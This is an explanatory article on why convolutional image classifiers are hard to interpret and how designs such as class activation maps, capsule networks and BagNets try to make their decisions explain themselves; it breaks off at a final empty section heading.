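# Self-explaining convolutional neural networks: why their decisions are hard to read and how they can be built to explain themselves

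## How a convolutional network reaches a decision

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by sliding small grids of numbers, called weights, across a picture, layer after layer. It learns the weights from labelled examples. Such a network can sort photographs into a thousand categories, but it returns only a category and some scores, without explaining the billions of multiplications that produced them. Designers of self-explaining networks try to arrange the computation so that the quantities that produce the answer also explain it. In mammography, for example, networks can match pathologists for accuracy, but clinicians want diagnostic features they can check before they trust a prediction, as Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*.

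*6 Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, traces the design to the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that respond to edges within one small patch of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima stacked artificial detectors of this kind into layers in 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and his collaborators had trained such layers to read handwritten ZIP codes. Convolutional networks remain central to computer vision, though they now share the field with vision transformers, a newer design that relates patches of an image to one another.

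### Filters and feature maps

A filter is a small grid of learned weights. To apply it, the program lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products and writes down the sum. Then it moves the filter along and repeats. The sums form a new grid, the feature map. (Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, use the word "kernel" for the filter, as many papers do.)

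Take a tiny image, three pixels by three, dark on the left and bright in the right-hand column, and a filter of two by two:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&9\\0&0&9\\0&0&9\end{pmatrix} \ast \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&18\\0&18\end{pmatrix}$$

In the upper left corner every pixel under the filter is 0, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 9) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 9) = 18. This filter gives a high value wherever brightness rises from left to right, so the 18s in the feature map mark the edge. At this stage the feature map still records both what the filter detected and where.

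The feature map came out smaller than the image because a two-wide filter fits into a three-wide image in only two places. Designers control the size with two settings. Padding adds a border of zeros around the input, and stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. For an input of width $i$, a filter of width $k$, padding $p$ and stride $s$, the output width is

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

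A stride of 2 roughly halves the height and width of the feature map. Dumoulin and Visin observe that it amounts to moving the filter one pixel at a time and keeping only every second result, so a strided convolution also discards positions.

A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), and a filter has a separate set of weights for each. The program adds the results across channels, so each filter produces one feature map, however many channels go in. A layer has many filters, and their feature maps become the channels of the next layer's input. Every filter after the first layer therefore combines the responses of many earlier filters.

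Between convolutions, the network applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Convolution is linear, and a chain of linear operations is equivalent to a single linear operation, so without something like the ReLU, a network of fifty layers could compute only what one layer could.

### One photograph through ResNet-50

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes ResNet-50, a network of fifty weighted layers from Microsoft Research. It is old for the field and much less accurate than the best current classifiers, but its design is simple and a good deal of the research on explanation uses it. The researchers trained their networks on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Training adjusts the weights until the right class tends to get the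 highest score, without anyone specifying what a particular filter should respond to.

| Stage | Grid | Channels | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution: 64 filters of 7 × 7, stride 2 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Max pooling: windows of 3 × 3, stride 2 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 200,704 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
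| Blocks 8–13 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Global average pooling | none | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Linear head | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each of the sixteen blocks contains three convolutions and a shortcut that carries the block's input around them. If $x$ is the input and $F(x)$ the result of the three convolutions, the block applies a ReLU to $F(x) + x$ and passes on the result. The convolutions only have to learn a correction to the input. Shortcuts allowed deeper networks to be more accurate. Without them, a 34-layer network had a higher error rate on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). With them, the 34-layer network had the lower error rate (25.0% against 27.9%).

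The convolutional layers up to the 7 × 7 grid make up the backbone. What remains is short enough to write out in full. Global average pooling replaces each of the 2,048 final feature maps by its mean over the 49 positions. The linear head then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those means. With $A_k(i,j)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, the score of class $c$ is

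$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{c,k} \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j),$$

where the weights $w_{c,k}$ and the constant $b_c$ come from training. These class scores, or logits, can be any number, positive or negative. A last formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so a class that leads a rival by 2 points comes out about 7.4 times as probable. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

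The last column of the table shows that global average pooling reduces every 49 numbers to one, by far the steepest cut in the network. A final feature map with 49 in one corner and zeros elsewhere has the same mean as a map with 1 in every cell, so the linear head receives the same input from either. The locations still exist one step earlier, however. Because averaging and weighting are both linear, the score can be divided among the 49 cells afterwards, which is the idea behind class activation maps.

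### Why designers pool

Pooling replaces the values in a region of a feature map with one number. Dive into Deep Learning's *6.5 Pooling* slides a two-by-two window, one step at a time, over a three-by-three grid that holds the numbers 0 to 8 in order. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window and gives 4, 5, 7 and 8. Average pooling gives 2, 3, 5 and 6. Five of the nine entries are not the largest in any window, so small changes to them don't affect the max pooling output. Every entry affects the average pooling output, but averaging weakens a strong isolated response. For example, it turns a single 1 among three zeros into 0.25, whereas max pooling keeps the 1.

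ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its grid five times, from 224 to 7. One halving uses max pooling, and the other four use convolutions with a stride of 2, whose weights are learned. VGG-19, the older network that He and colleagues used as a reference, has five max pooling layers. The objection that max pooling loses location therefore applies more to VGG-19 than to ResNet-50, while an objection to shrinking the grid applies to both.

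The most obvious reason to shrink a feature map is to reduce computation. Halving its height and width leaves a quarter of the positions, so the same filters need a quarter of the multiplications. Kaiming He and colleagues double the number of filters whenever the height and width halve, which keeps the computation per layer about constant. As the table shows, the network loses spatial resolution but describes each remaining position with more values.

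Shrinking also widens the receptive field, the part of the input image that can affect a given value inside the network. Two layers of three-by-three filters with stride 1 have a receptive field five pixels wide. If the first of them has a stride of 2, the width becomes seven, because neighbouring cells in the second layer's input now lie two pixels apart in the image. For a chain of $L$ layers with filter widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width

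$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

Extra layers add to the receptive field, and strides multiply it. A classifier needs a wide field because a cell whose field covers only a patch of fur gets no information about the animal's overall shape. Across a range of networks, Araujo, Norris and Sim found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the receptive field's size. They only conjecture that a large field is necessary, because the networks also differed in depth, number of filters and other respects.

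ResNet-50 has a computed receptive field of 483 pixels at the final 7 × 7 grid, more than twice the width of the photograph. Neighbouring cells are centred 32 pixels apart, but a cell in the middle can in principle depend on every pixel of the picture, so a high value there need not mean that the evidence came from the area directly beneath it.

In practice, a value deep in the network depends mostly on a smaller area of the image than its theoretical receptive field. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) counted the routes by which a pixel can influence a value several layers up. With four layers of two-wide filters (in one dimension, all weights equal to 1), five pixels can affect the output, by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 routes respectively, so the middle pixel has six times the influence of the outermost. With more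 layers, this pattern approaches a bell curve. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to that number, so the fraction of the field that has much influence shrinks with depth. In a network they trained to label street scenes pixel by pixel, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective field, the part with much influence, was about 100 pixels wide before training and nearly 150 after. The mathematics assumes simplified networks, but the measurement on a trained network is consistent with it, and Luo and colleagues inferred that deep layers may retain more information about position than people had assumed.

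Historically, the main reason for pooling was to tolerate small shifts, since a cat moved one pixel to the left is still a cat. A pooling layer tolerates only some of these shifts. In the textbook's test, a single response moves along a row of a four-by-four feature map, under two-by-two max pooling with stride 2. The output stays the same while the response remains inside one block, and moves by a whole cell when the response crosses into the next. A one-pixel move therefore leaves the output unchanged from half of the starting columns. Pooling over the entire map removes this dependence, since the maximum or the mean is the same wherever the response is. But in a network with strides, the feature maps themselves change when the picture moves by a fraction of the total stride. For ResNet-50, whose strides multiply to 32, the pooled output is guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts in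 multiples of 32 pixels, and only for content away from the borders.

### What an explanation has to be

There are two ways to explain the decisions of a network such as this one. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a network that was not designed to explain itself. The method might, for instance, hide parts of the image and measure how the class score changes. A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the network itself uses to compute its prediction. Ji and colleagues list several names for networks with built-in explanations, including "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design", and group these networks by what the explanation consists of: contributions of input features, transparent functions, concepts, prototypes (stored cases that the network compares with new ones) or logical rules.

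They also describe these networks as giving a prediction and an explanation at the same time. An explanation is built in only if the network uses it to make the prediction. A network could otherwise produce a label from one branch and, at the same time, a fluent justification from another, and the justification might have no bearing on the label.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what determined the prediction. Suppose a network labels a photograph "gull" largely because there is sea in the background. A heat map that highlights the beak would be unfaithful, even though it would look more sensible to a birdwatcher than a faithful map that highlights the waves. The faithful map would look wrong because the network relied largely on the background. Plausibility to a human reader is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. A better test is to intervene on the image, for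 example by replacing the sea with a field, and check whether the score for "gull" falls.

Ji and colleagues hold that post-hoc methods struggle to be faithful, which is a large part of the case for building explanations into the network. But many self-explaining networks compute exact contributions only for a small set of late feature maps, then stretch the result over the image's pixels, which is an approximation. When receptive fields are as wide as ResNet-50's, the resulting pixel map can mislead even if the contributions computed on the feature maps are exact.

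A faithful explanation can still be hard to understand. ResNet-50 computes the score for the winning class by multiplying each of 2,048 channel means by its weight for that class, then adding the results and a constant. A list of these terms describes the network's last step accurately. But an entry such as "channel 1,207 contributed 0.8" does not help a reader understand why the network chose "gull" unless the reader knows what channel 1,207 responds to.

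Researchers disagree about why that list isn't a usable reason. Some blame pooling, which discards the location of the evidence, and think a better network would keep a map of it all the way to the score. Others blame mixed filters, because a channel that responds to several unrelated things (a "polysemantic" channel) can't serve as a reason even when its location is known. Others blame the whole nonlinear computation, in which dozens of layers of filters and ReLUs leave no single set of weights that a person could inspect. Those who build networks around training examples or named concepts think the missing piece is a human vocabulary, because training on class labels alone never ties a network's internal quantities to things that people have words for. And some researchers think ordinary networks are already readable but the tools for reading them are poor.

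## The case against pooling

The charge that pooling destroys what an explanation needs rests on a small piece of arithmetic. Here are two windows from one feature map, with the value that max pooling passes on from each:

$$\begin{pmatrix}9&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\longrightarrow 9 \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&9\end{pmatrix}\longrightarrow 9$$

The strong response is at the top left of one window and at the bottom right of the other, but the next layer receives a 9 in both cases. Each two-by-two pooling step merges four positions into one. VGG-19 has five of these steps, which together reduce each block of 32 by 32 positions to a single cell. If the network did nothing else between them, a high value in that cell could have come from any of 1,024 positions.

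If the layers that make the decision never receive a response's position within its pooling block, a built-in explanation can't include that position, even if the heat map has a finer resolution.

Designers accepted this loss knowingly. Kelleher and Dobnik (2018), in *What is not where*, quote Yann LeCun's 1989 argument that a feature's precise location doesn't matter for classification, so a network can lose some of that information. They were studying programs that write captions for photographs, where location does matter. Using published examples, they argued that these programs detect which objects are present but get the relations between them largely from the statistics of language. Even in classification, a network can ignore too much. King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, give the example of a handwritten 6. A classifier should recognise the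 6 when it is slightly tilted, but one that ignored every rotation could not tell it from a 9.

### Recording the position of the maximum

The loss became a practical problem when Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried to see which pattern in a photograph had caused a given response deep inside a network. They set all the other responses in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Convolution can be approximately reversed by using the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally. Max pooling has no such reverse, because a 9 in its output could have come from any of four cells.

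Their solution was to run the photograph forwards first and record the position of the maximum in every window. They called these records switches. With a switch that reads "top left", the first window above comes back as

$$9 \longrightarrow \begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Unpooling puts the 9 back in its place, but the 1, 2 and 3 are lost. After each unpooling step, they applied a ReLU and then the flipped filters. The resulting pictures could be informative. For example, one feature map in the fifth layer responded most strongly to image patches that seemed to have little in common, and the pictures showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

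Average pooling has no maximum to record. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) reports that projections through max pooling kept many of the edges in the input image, while projections through average pooling had no discernible structure. Max pooling is therefore less harmful than average pooling for tracing a response backwards.

The switches also reveal a gap in the argument against pooling. The later layers never receive them, so the network cannot use the exact position of a response, but anyone who keeps a record of the computation can still see that the response at the top left produced the 9. Zeiler and Fergus also located evidence without switches, by sliding a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible,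 the network's answer became "tennis ball".

### Taking the pooling layers out

Removing max pooling would be enough if it were the whole problem. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) tried removing it for reasons of accuracy. They used three small networks (A, B and C) and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and built three variants of each network. The first dropped the pooling layers and raised the stride of the convolution before them. The second replaced each pooling layer with a new convolution of stride 2. Because this adds weights, the third was a control that kept the pooling layers and added an extra convolution. The table gives the percentage of test images each network misclassified.

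| Network | Original, with max pooling | Pooling dropped, stride raised | Pooling replaced by convolution | Control: extra convolution and pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.47 | 13.46 | 10.30 | 10.21 |
| B | 10.20 | 10.98 | 9.10 | 9.33 |
| C | 9.74 | 10.19 | 9.08 | 9.31 |

The all-convolutional networks, whose pooling layers had been replaced, were about as accurate as the controls. On ImageNet, a larger version had an error rate of 41.2%, against 40.7% for a well-known 2012 network that used pooling and had six times as many weights. Springenberg and colleagues presented that run as a proof of concept. Later designs, including ResNet-50, also dropped most pooling layers.

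But strides discard positions too. Springenberg and colleagues point out that raising the stride to 2 keeps only the top-left response of each window. The two windows at the start of this section would then give 9 and 1, and the strong response in the second would be lost. A new convolution with learned weights can do better. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the windows give 29 and 50, so the next layer can tell them apart. It still can't recover the original values, since a window with 29 at the top left and zeros elsewhere also gives 29. Four suitable filters would preserve all four values, but the all-convolutional networks kept the number of channels the same as they halved the grid's height and width, leaving one number for every four. The networks learn what to keep from class labels, so they preserve location only where it helps to get the class right.

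The all-convolutional network was also no easier to trace. It had no switches to record, so Springenberg and colleagues hoped to run it backwards without reference to any particular photograph. This worked for the lowest layers but produced no recognisable structure in the higher ones. They attributed this to the filters in high layers, each of which responds to many different arrangements of pixels, so there is no single picture to recover. They got sharp images only with a new method, guided backpropagation. In place of the switches, it uses a record of which ReLUs let a value through on the way forward, and it discards negative signals on the way back.

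### Hinton's objection

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to introduce the standard method for training neural networks, has a different complaint, about what the network itself can work out. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) argue in *Transforming Auto-encoders* that after several rounds of shrinking, the high-level features of a convolutional network are very uncertain in their pose, meaning their position, orientation and size. The network may detect a nose and a mouth, but it cannot compute precisely how they are placed relative to each other, which it needs to do to recognise whose face it is. Explaining its decision as "a nose directly above a mouth" would therefore misdescribe what the network computed, even if the photograph showed exactly that.

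Hinton (2016) was blunter in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA*, a repost of answers he had given on Reddit in 2014. He called pooling "a big mistake" and added that "the fact that it works so well is a disaster". People who quote this answer tend to leave out his concession that pooling windows preserve position accurately if they overlap enough, through what he calls coarse coding. For example, windows three cells wide that move two cells at a time cover cells 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7 of a row. A lone response in cell 3 appears in the first two windows, one in cell 4 appears only in the middle window, and one in cell 5 appears in the last two. Away from the ends of the row, the pattern of outputs identifies the cell exactly. Windows of this size and stride were typical when Hinton wrote, and ResNet-50 has them in its one max pooling layer. The pattern becomes ambiguous when several strong responses are close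 together, so the concession only weakens his objection.

His preferred remedy was to represent pose explicitly, as computer graphics does. The matrix $T_A$ describes the pose of a mouth in the image, and $T_{AC}$ describes how a mouth relates to the face it belongs to. Their product $T_A T_{AC}$ predicts the face's pose. A nose gives another prediction, $T_B T_{BC}$. If the two predictions match, the nose and mouth are in the right arrangement to form a face. They don't match if the mouth is where an eye should be. When the camera moves, $T_A$ and $T_B$ change, but $T_{AC}$ and $T_{BC}$ stay the same, so the network has to learn the layout of a face only once.

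### How a capsule network works

Six years later Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, turned this into a working classifier, the CapsNet. A capsule is a group of neurons that together output a vector instead of a single number. The length of the vector stands for the probability that some entity, such as a pen stroke or a digit, is present. Its direction stands for the entity's properties, including its pose. To serve as a probability the length must stay below 1, so each capsule $j$ passes its total input $\mathbf{s}_j$ through a squashing function,

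$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{\mathbf{s}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert},$$

which changes the length and leaves the direction alone. An input of length 0.1 comes out with length 0.01, an input of length 1 with 0.5, and an input of length 3 with 0.9.

Each capsule $i$ in one layer multiplies its output $\mathbf{u}_i$ by a learned matrix $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$ to predict the output of each capsule $j$ in the layer above. The total input to $j$ is a weighted sum of these predictions:

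$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} = \mathbf{W}_{ij}\mathbf{u}_i, \qquad \mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}}.$$

The routing weights $c_{ij}$ divide the output of capsule $i$ among the capsules above it and sum to 1. The network computes them afresh for every image, rather than fixing them in training, by a procedure called routing by agreement. All the $b_{ij}$ start at zero, so each capsule's output goes equally to every possible parent. The network computes the parents' outputs, then adds to each $b_{ij}$ the scalar product $\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$, which is large when the prediction points the same way as the parent's output. It usually runs this cycle three times in all.

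Take a nose capsule and a mouth capsule with two possible parents, "face" and "boat". Suppose that both predict the vector (1, 0) for the face, while for the boat the nose predicts (1, 0) and the mouth predicts (−1, 0). The boat's inputs cancel out and the face's add up:

| Round | Routing weight from each part to "face" | Length of "face" | Length of "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
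| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0 |

Sabour and colleagues regarded max pooling as a very primitive form of routing, because it passes on the strongest response in a window whether or not that response fits with anything else. In a CapsNet, each part contributes most to whichever whole other parts also support.

The routing weights could have provided a built-in explanation of each decision, because they are part of the calculation that produces the class score and they differ from image to image. If each weight showed how strongly a part belonged to a whole, a reader could start from the winning class and follow the largest weights down to the parts that supported it. Each part's vector would give its pose, including its location. Sabour and colleagues called the expected structure a parse tree, by analogy with the diagram of a sentence's grammar.

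### Results on digits, and afterwards

The first CapsNet was small, with 1,152 low-level capsules, ten digit capsules and a single stage of routing between them. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, its error rate was 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many weights. On pairs of digits whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average, its error rate was 5.2%, against 8.1% for a convolutional network. After training on digits that had only been shifted, it recognised 79% of digits that had also been slightly rotated, stretched or skewed, compared with 66% for a conventional network with max pooling.

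Some evidence also suggested that people could interpret the numbers in a capsule. During training, a second network redrew each digit from the 16 numbers in its capsule. The researchers changed one number at a time to see how the drawing changed. One of the 16 almost always controlled the digit's width, and others controlled the thickness of the stroke or the size of the loop in a 6.

It is less clear how much of this came from routing. With a single round, all the routing weights are equal. When Sabour and colleagues left out the redrawing task, one round gave an MNIST error of 0.34% and three rounds gave 0.35%. Routing did help on the overlapping digits. With the redrawing task included, going from one round to three cut the error from 7.5% to 5.2%. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, seven CapsNets combined had an error of 10.6%, worse than the 9.08% that a single all-convolutional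 network had reached three years before. The researchers blamed the varied backgrounds, since a CapsNet tends to try to account for everything in the picture.

Many variants followed, including *Matrix capsules with EM routing* (Hinton and Frosst, 2018), which gave each capsule a four-by-four pose matrix and used a different routing procedure. Other groups then tested parts of the design. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) compared five routing procedures with equal or random weights, and the procedures often did worse. In most cases routing pushed the weights towards extremes without changing the classification. The nose and mouth example behaves the same way, since "face" is already ahead after the first round. Weights that can move from equal to lopsided without changing the answer are poor evidence of why the network gave that answer. *Capsule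 Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) removed the components of a CapsNet one by one and found that both routing and the matrices that compute the predictions could make it less robust. Simple convolutional networks did better, including on distorted and overlapping digits, where the CapsNet had achieved its best results.

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested the parse tree most directly in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, training 121 architectures, many deeper than the original. If routing builds a tree for each image, a capsule should send its output to different parents in different images. They scored how much this choice varied. A capsule that always used one parent at a time, and used all of them equally often, would score the number of parents available. In a network with four stages of routing, the two middle stages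 scored only 1.72 and 1.79, with about seven and six parents still in use, so routes there hardly depended on the image. Only the last stage, next to the class labels, varied much more.

The capsules did not behave like parts either. Every capsule in the lowest layer was active for every image, although a part should be present in some pictures and absent from others. In higher layers, many capsules had stopped responding to anything, including 63% in the fourth layer of that network and up to 84% in others. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced this to the training procedure. The correction to a capsule's weights is proportional to the capsule's output, and the correction to its output is proportional to those weights, so once both are near zero neither recovers. Equal routing weights, which keep every capsule in use, gave better accuracy than routing by agreement. The best capsule variant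 they could find in the literature classified 60.07% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the best convolutional networks at the time classified about 90% correctly. They tested only the original kind of routing, but expected similar trouble in variants that compute the weights in a similar way.

Some researchers have since tried to impose the tree. *ParseCaps* (2024), a design for medical images, sets small routing weights to zero, so that each part connects only to its most relevant parents. Allowing just one parent per part, as a strict tree requires, lost too many features and led to overfitting. Hinton proposed GLOM, which uses no routing, but according to *FedPartWhole* (2024) an implementation of it fails on complex natural images such as those in ImageNet.

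These tests leave open whether capsules fail at finding parts or at assembling them, because ordinary photographs come without a list of their parts. In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) generated images of characters built from lines, so they knew every part and its pose. The original CapsNet needed more training images than a small modern convolutional network to reach the same accuracy. When both received information about the parts instead of the raw image, they performed about equally well. The CapsNet's main weakness was therefore finding parts, and it had no clear advantage in assembling them, which is the job routing was invented for. Hinton's objection to pooling does not depend on capsules, and a network without them can learn to assemble parts precisely. The best model that Levi and van der Wilk tried on that task alone used self-attention, the mechanism of the transformer,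 and had less than a tenth of the error of its rivals. But the convolutional network that beat the CapsNet on whole images shrank its grid with strides and ended in global average pooling.

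## Keeping a map of the evidence

Capsules were an attempt to replace pooling. A less radical group of researchers keeps the final average but shows what went into it. In their view, a network explains its decision if the class score is a sum over places in the image and the reader can see every term. Instead of a list of 2,048 channel contributions, the reader gets a map of how much evidence each place gives for or against "gull".

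### Swapping the average and the linear head

ResNet-50 averages each final feature map over its $N = 49$ positions and then applies the linear head. The same score comes out if the order is reversed:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,A_k(i,j).$$

The right-hand side applies the linear head at each position and then averages the results. The head and the averaging only multiply by constants and add, so they can be done in either order, and the average of $N$ copies of $b_c$ is still $b_c$. The grid $M_c$ is an evidence map for class $c$.

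Suppose a network has four positions and two feature maps. The score for class A depends on the first map, and the score for class B depends on the second.

| Position | Features | Evidence for A | Evidence for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Average | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 1.5 |

B wins by 1.5 to 1, even though the strongest single piece of evidence is for A, because several moderate values can outweigh one high value in an average. A reader who looked only for the brightest cell would wrongly guess A. With global max pooling, A would have won by 4 to 2.

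A map for one class can also mislead when read without the others. The softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so adding the same pattern to every class's map would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the map for A from the map for B cancels any such shared pattern. Here the difference is −4, 2, 2, 2, with an average of 0.5, and it shows that position 1 counted heavily against B, the winning class.

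Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, called these grids class activation maps, or CAMs. (They set $b_c$ to zero, which hardly affected accuracy, and used sums instead of averages, which changes only the scale.) To test whether a network trained only on class labels could locate objects, they enlarged each map to the size of the photograph and drew a box around the largest connected region above 20% of the map's maximum. A modified GoogLeNet failed on 43.0% of the ImageNet photographs, meaning that none of its five best guesses had both the right label and a good enough box. With global max pooling instead of average pooling, it failed on 45.3%. Their explanation was that a network can raise a maximum by responding to one part of an object, such as a dog's head, but raises an average by responding to all the parts it can find. The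 size of the grid mattered more. The modified network had a 14 × 14 grid because they had removed some late layers, and the original GoogLeNet, with a 7 × 7 grid, failed on 49.3%.

Those figures measure how well the maps find objects, not how faithfully they show what the network relied on. If a network recognises gulls from the sea around them, a faithful map would highlight the sea, and a box based on that map would be in the wrong place.

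The identity requires a linear head directly after the average. VGG networks have several layers with ReLUs there, so researchers often use a post-hoc method called Grad-CAM instead. It weights each feature map by its average gradient, which is how much the class score changes per small change in a map value, averaged over all positions. In ResNet-50 the gradient is $w_{c,k}/49$ everywhere, so Grad-CAM gives the same class activation map, but with a different scale, without the constant, and with negative values set to zero. In a VGG network the gradient differs between positions, and the average can hide this. Suppose a feature map has a 3 at the top and a 3 at the bottom, and the next layer multiplies the top value by 1 and the bottom value by 0. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both positions 1.5, although the bottom one contributed nothing to the score.

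This happens in trained networks too. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network on ImageNet with certain weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 24% of the picture could not affect the output. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives still highlighted objects there. HiResCAM, which weights each position separately, is an exception by design.

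### From the grid to the photograph

Enlarging a 7 × 7 map to the size of the photograph assumes that each cell reflects the pixels beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", though it adds that convolutional layers keep information roughly in place.

In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested the assumption by gradually altering a photograph's pixels to push the values in one cell of the final grid towards zero. The pixels that changed most were the ones the cell depended on. In a picture of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101 depended on a small area such as an ear, while others drew on much of the body and the background. In a 34-layer face-recognition network, cells depended on pixels roughly beneath them, but in networks of 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row drew on the middle of the face. These examples don't show how often an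 enlarged map misleads. Luo and colleagues' finding that influence is concentrated near the middle of the receptive field suggests that many enlarged maps are roughly right. But *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) points out that a typical area of influence doesn't identify which pixels drove a feature in a particular image.

### BagNets

The surest way to know which pixels a cell reflects is to prevent it from depending on any others. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this by replacing most of the 3 × 3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. By varying how many 3 × 3 filters they kept, they built networks whose final cells had receptive fields 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. They named these networks BagNets after the "bag of words" method, which classifies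 documents by counting their words and ignoring the order.

A BagNet turns each small patch into 2,048 numbers, applies a linear head to get that patch's evidence for every class, and averages the evidence over all patches. The algebra is the same as for a class activation map, but each cell now comes from one small, known patch of the image. If a patch of sky adds to the score for "gull", its contribution depends only on those 33 by 33 pixels.

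One consequence is easy to test. Let $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ be changes to parts of the image $x$ that lie further apart than the width of a patch. Then the effect of making all the changes together equals the sum of their separate effects:

$$s_c(x) - s_c\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(s_c(x) - s_c(x + \delta_i)\big).$$

In an ordinary network, the effect of hiding several parts of a photograph together can differ from the sum of their separate effects, because the effect of hiding a wheel may depend on whether the frame is visible. Brendel and Bethge masked patches one at a time and then together in several ordinary networks. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more, so their scores are harder to divide among separate pieces of the photograph.

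The maps helped find mistakes and shortcuts. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the ImageNet photographs hold up their catch. They recognised book jackets by the text on them, and confused them with T-shirts with writing on them. One BagNet mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the most influential patches in that picture showed the rounded green edges of sliced cucumber.

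The same patches mattered to ordinary networks. When the researchers masked the 100 small squares that a BagNet's map ranked highest, ResNet-50's probability for its leading class fell to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the BagNet's patch size. When four post-hoc methods with full access to ResNet-50 chose the squares instead, the probability fell only to between 0.38 and 0.55.

The drawback is that a BagNet ignores how distant parts are arranged. Five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. This is close to the opposite of what Hinton wanted, since a BagNet can detect a nose and a mouth but cannot check that one is above the other unless both fit in a patch. BagNet-33 nevertheless had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, so arrangement matters less there than one might expect. A designer still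 has to choose between wide receptive fields, which let a network use the arrangement of parts, and narrow ones, which make it possible to say exactly which part supplied which evidence.

A BagNet is transparent only down to the patch, because dozens of nonlinear layers still turn the pixels inside each patch into evidence. The exact size of that evidence mattered little. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each cell's value with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, top-five accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original for some thresholds. As in the example with four positions, the number of places that support a class can matter more than how strongly the best one supports it.

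### Letting the network weight the positions

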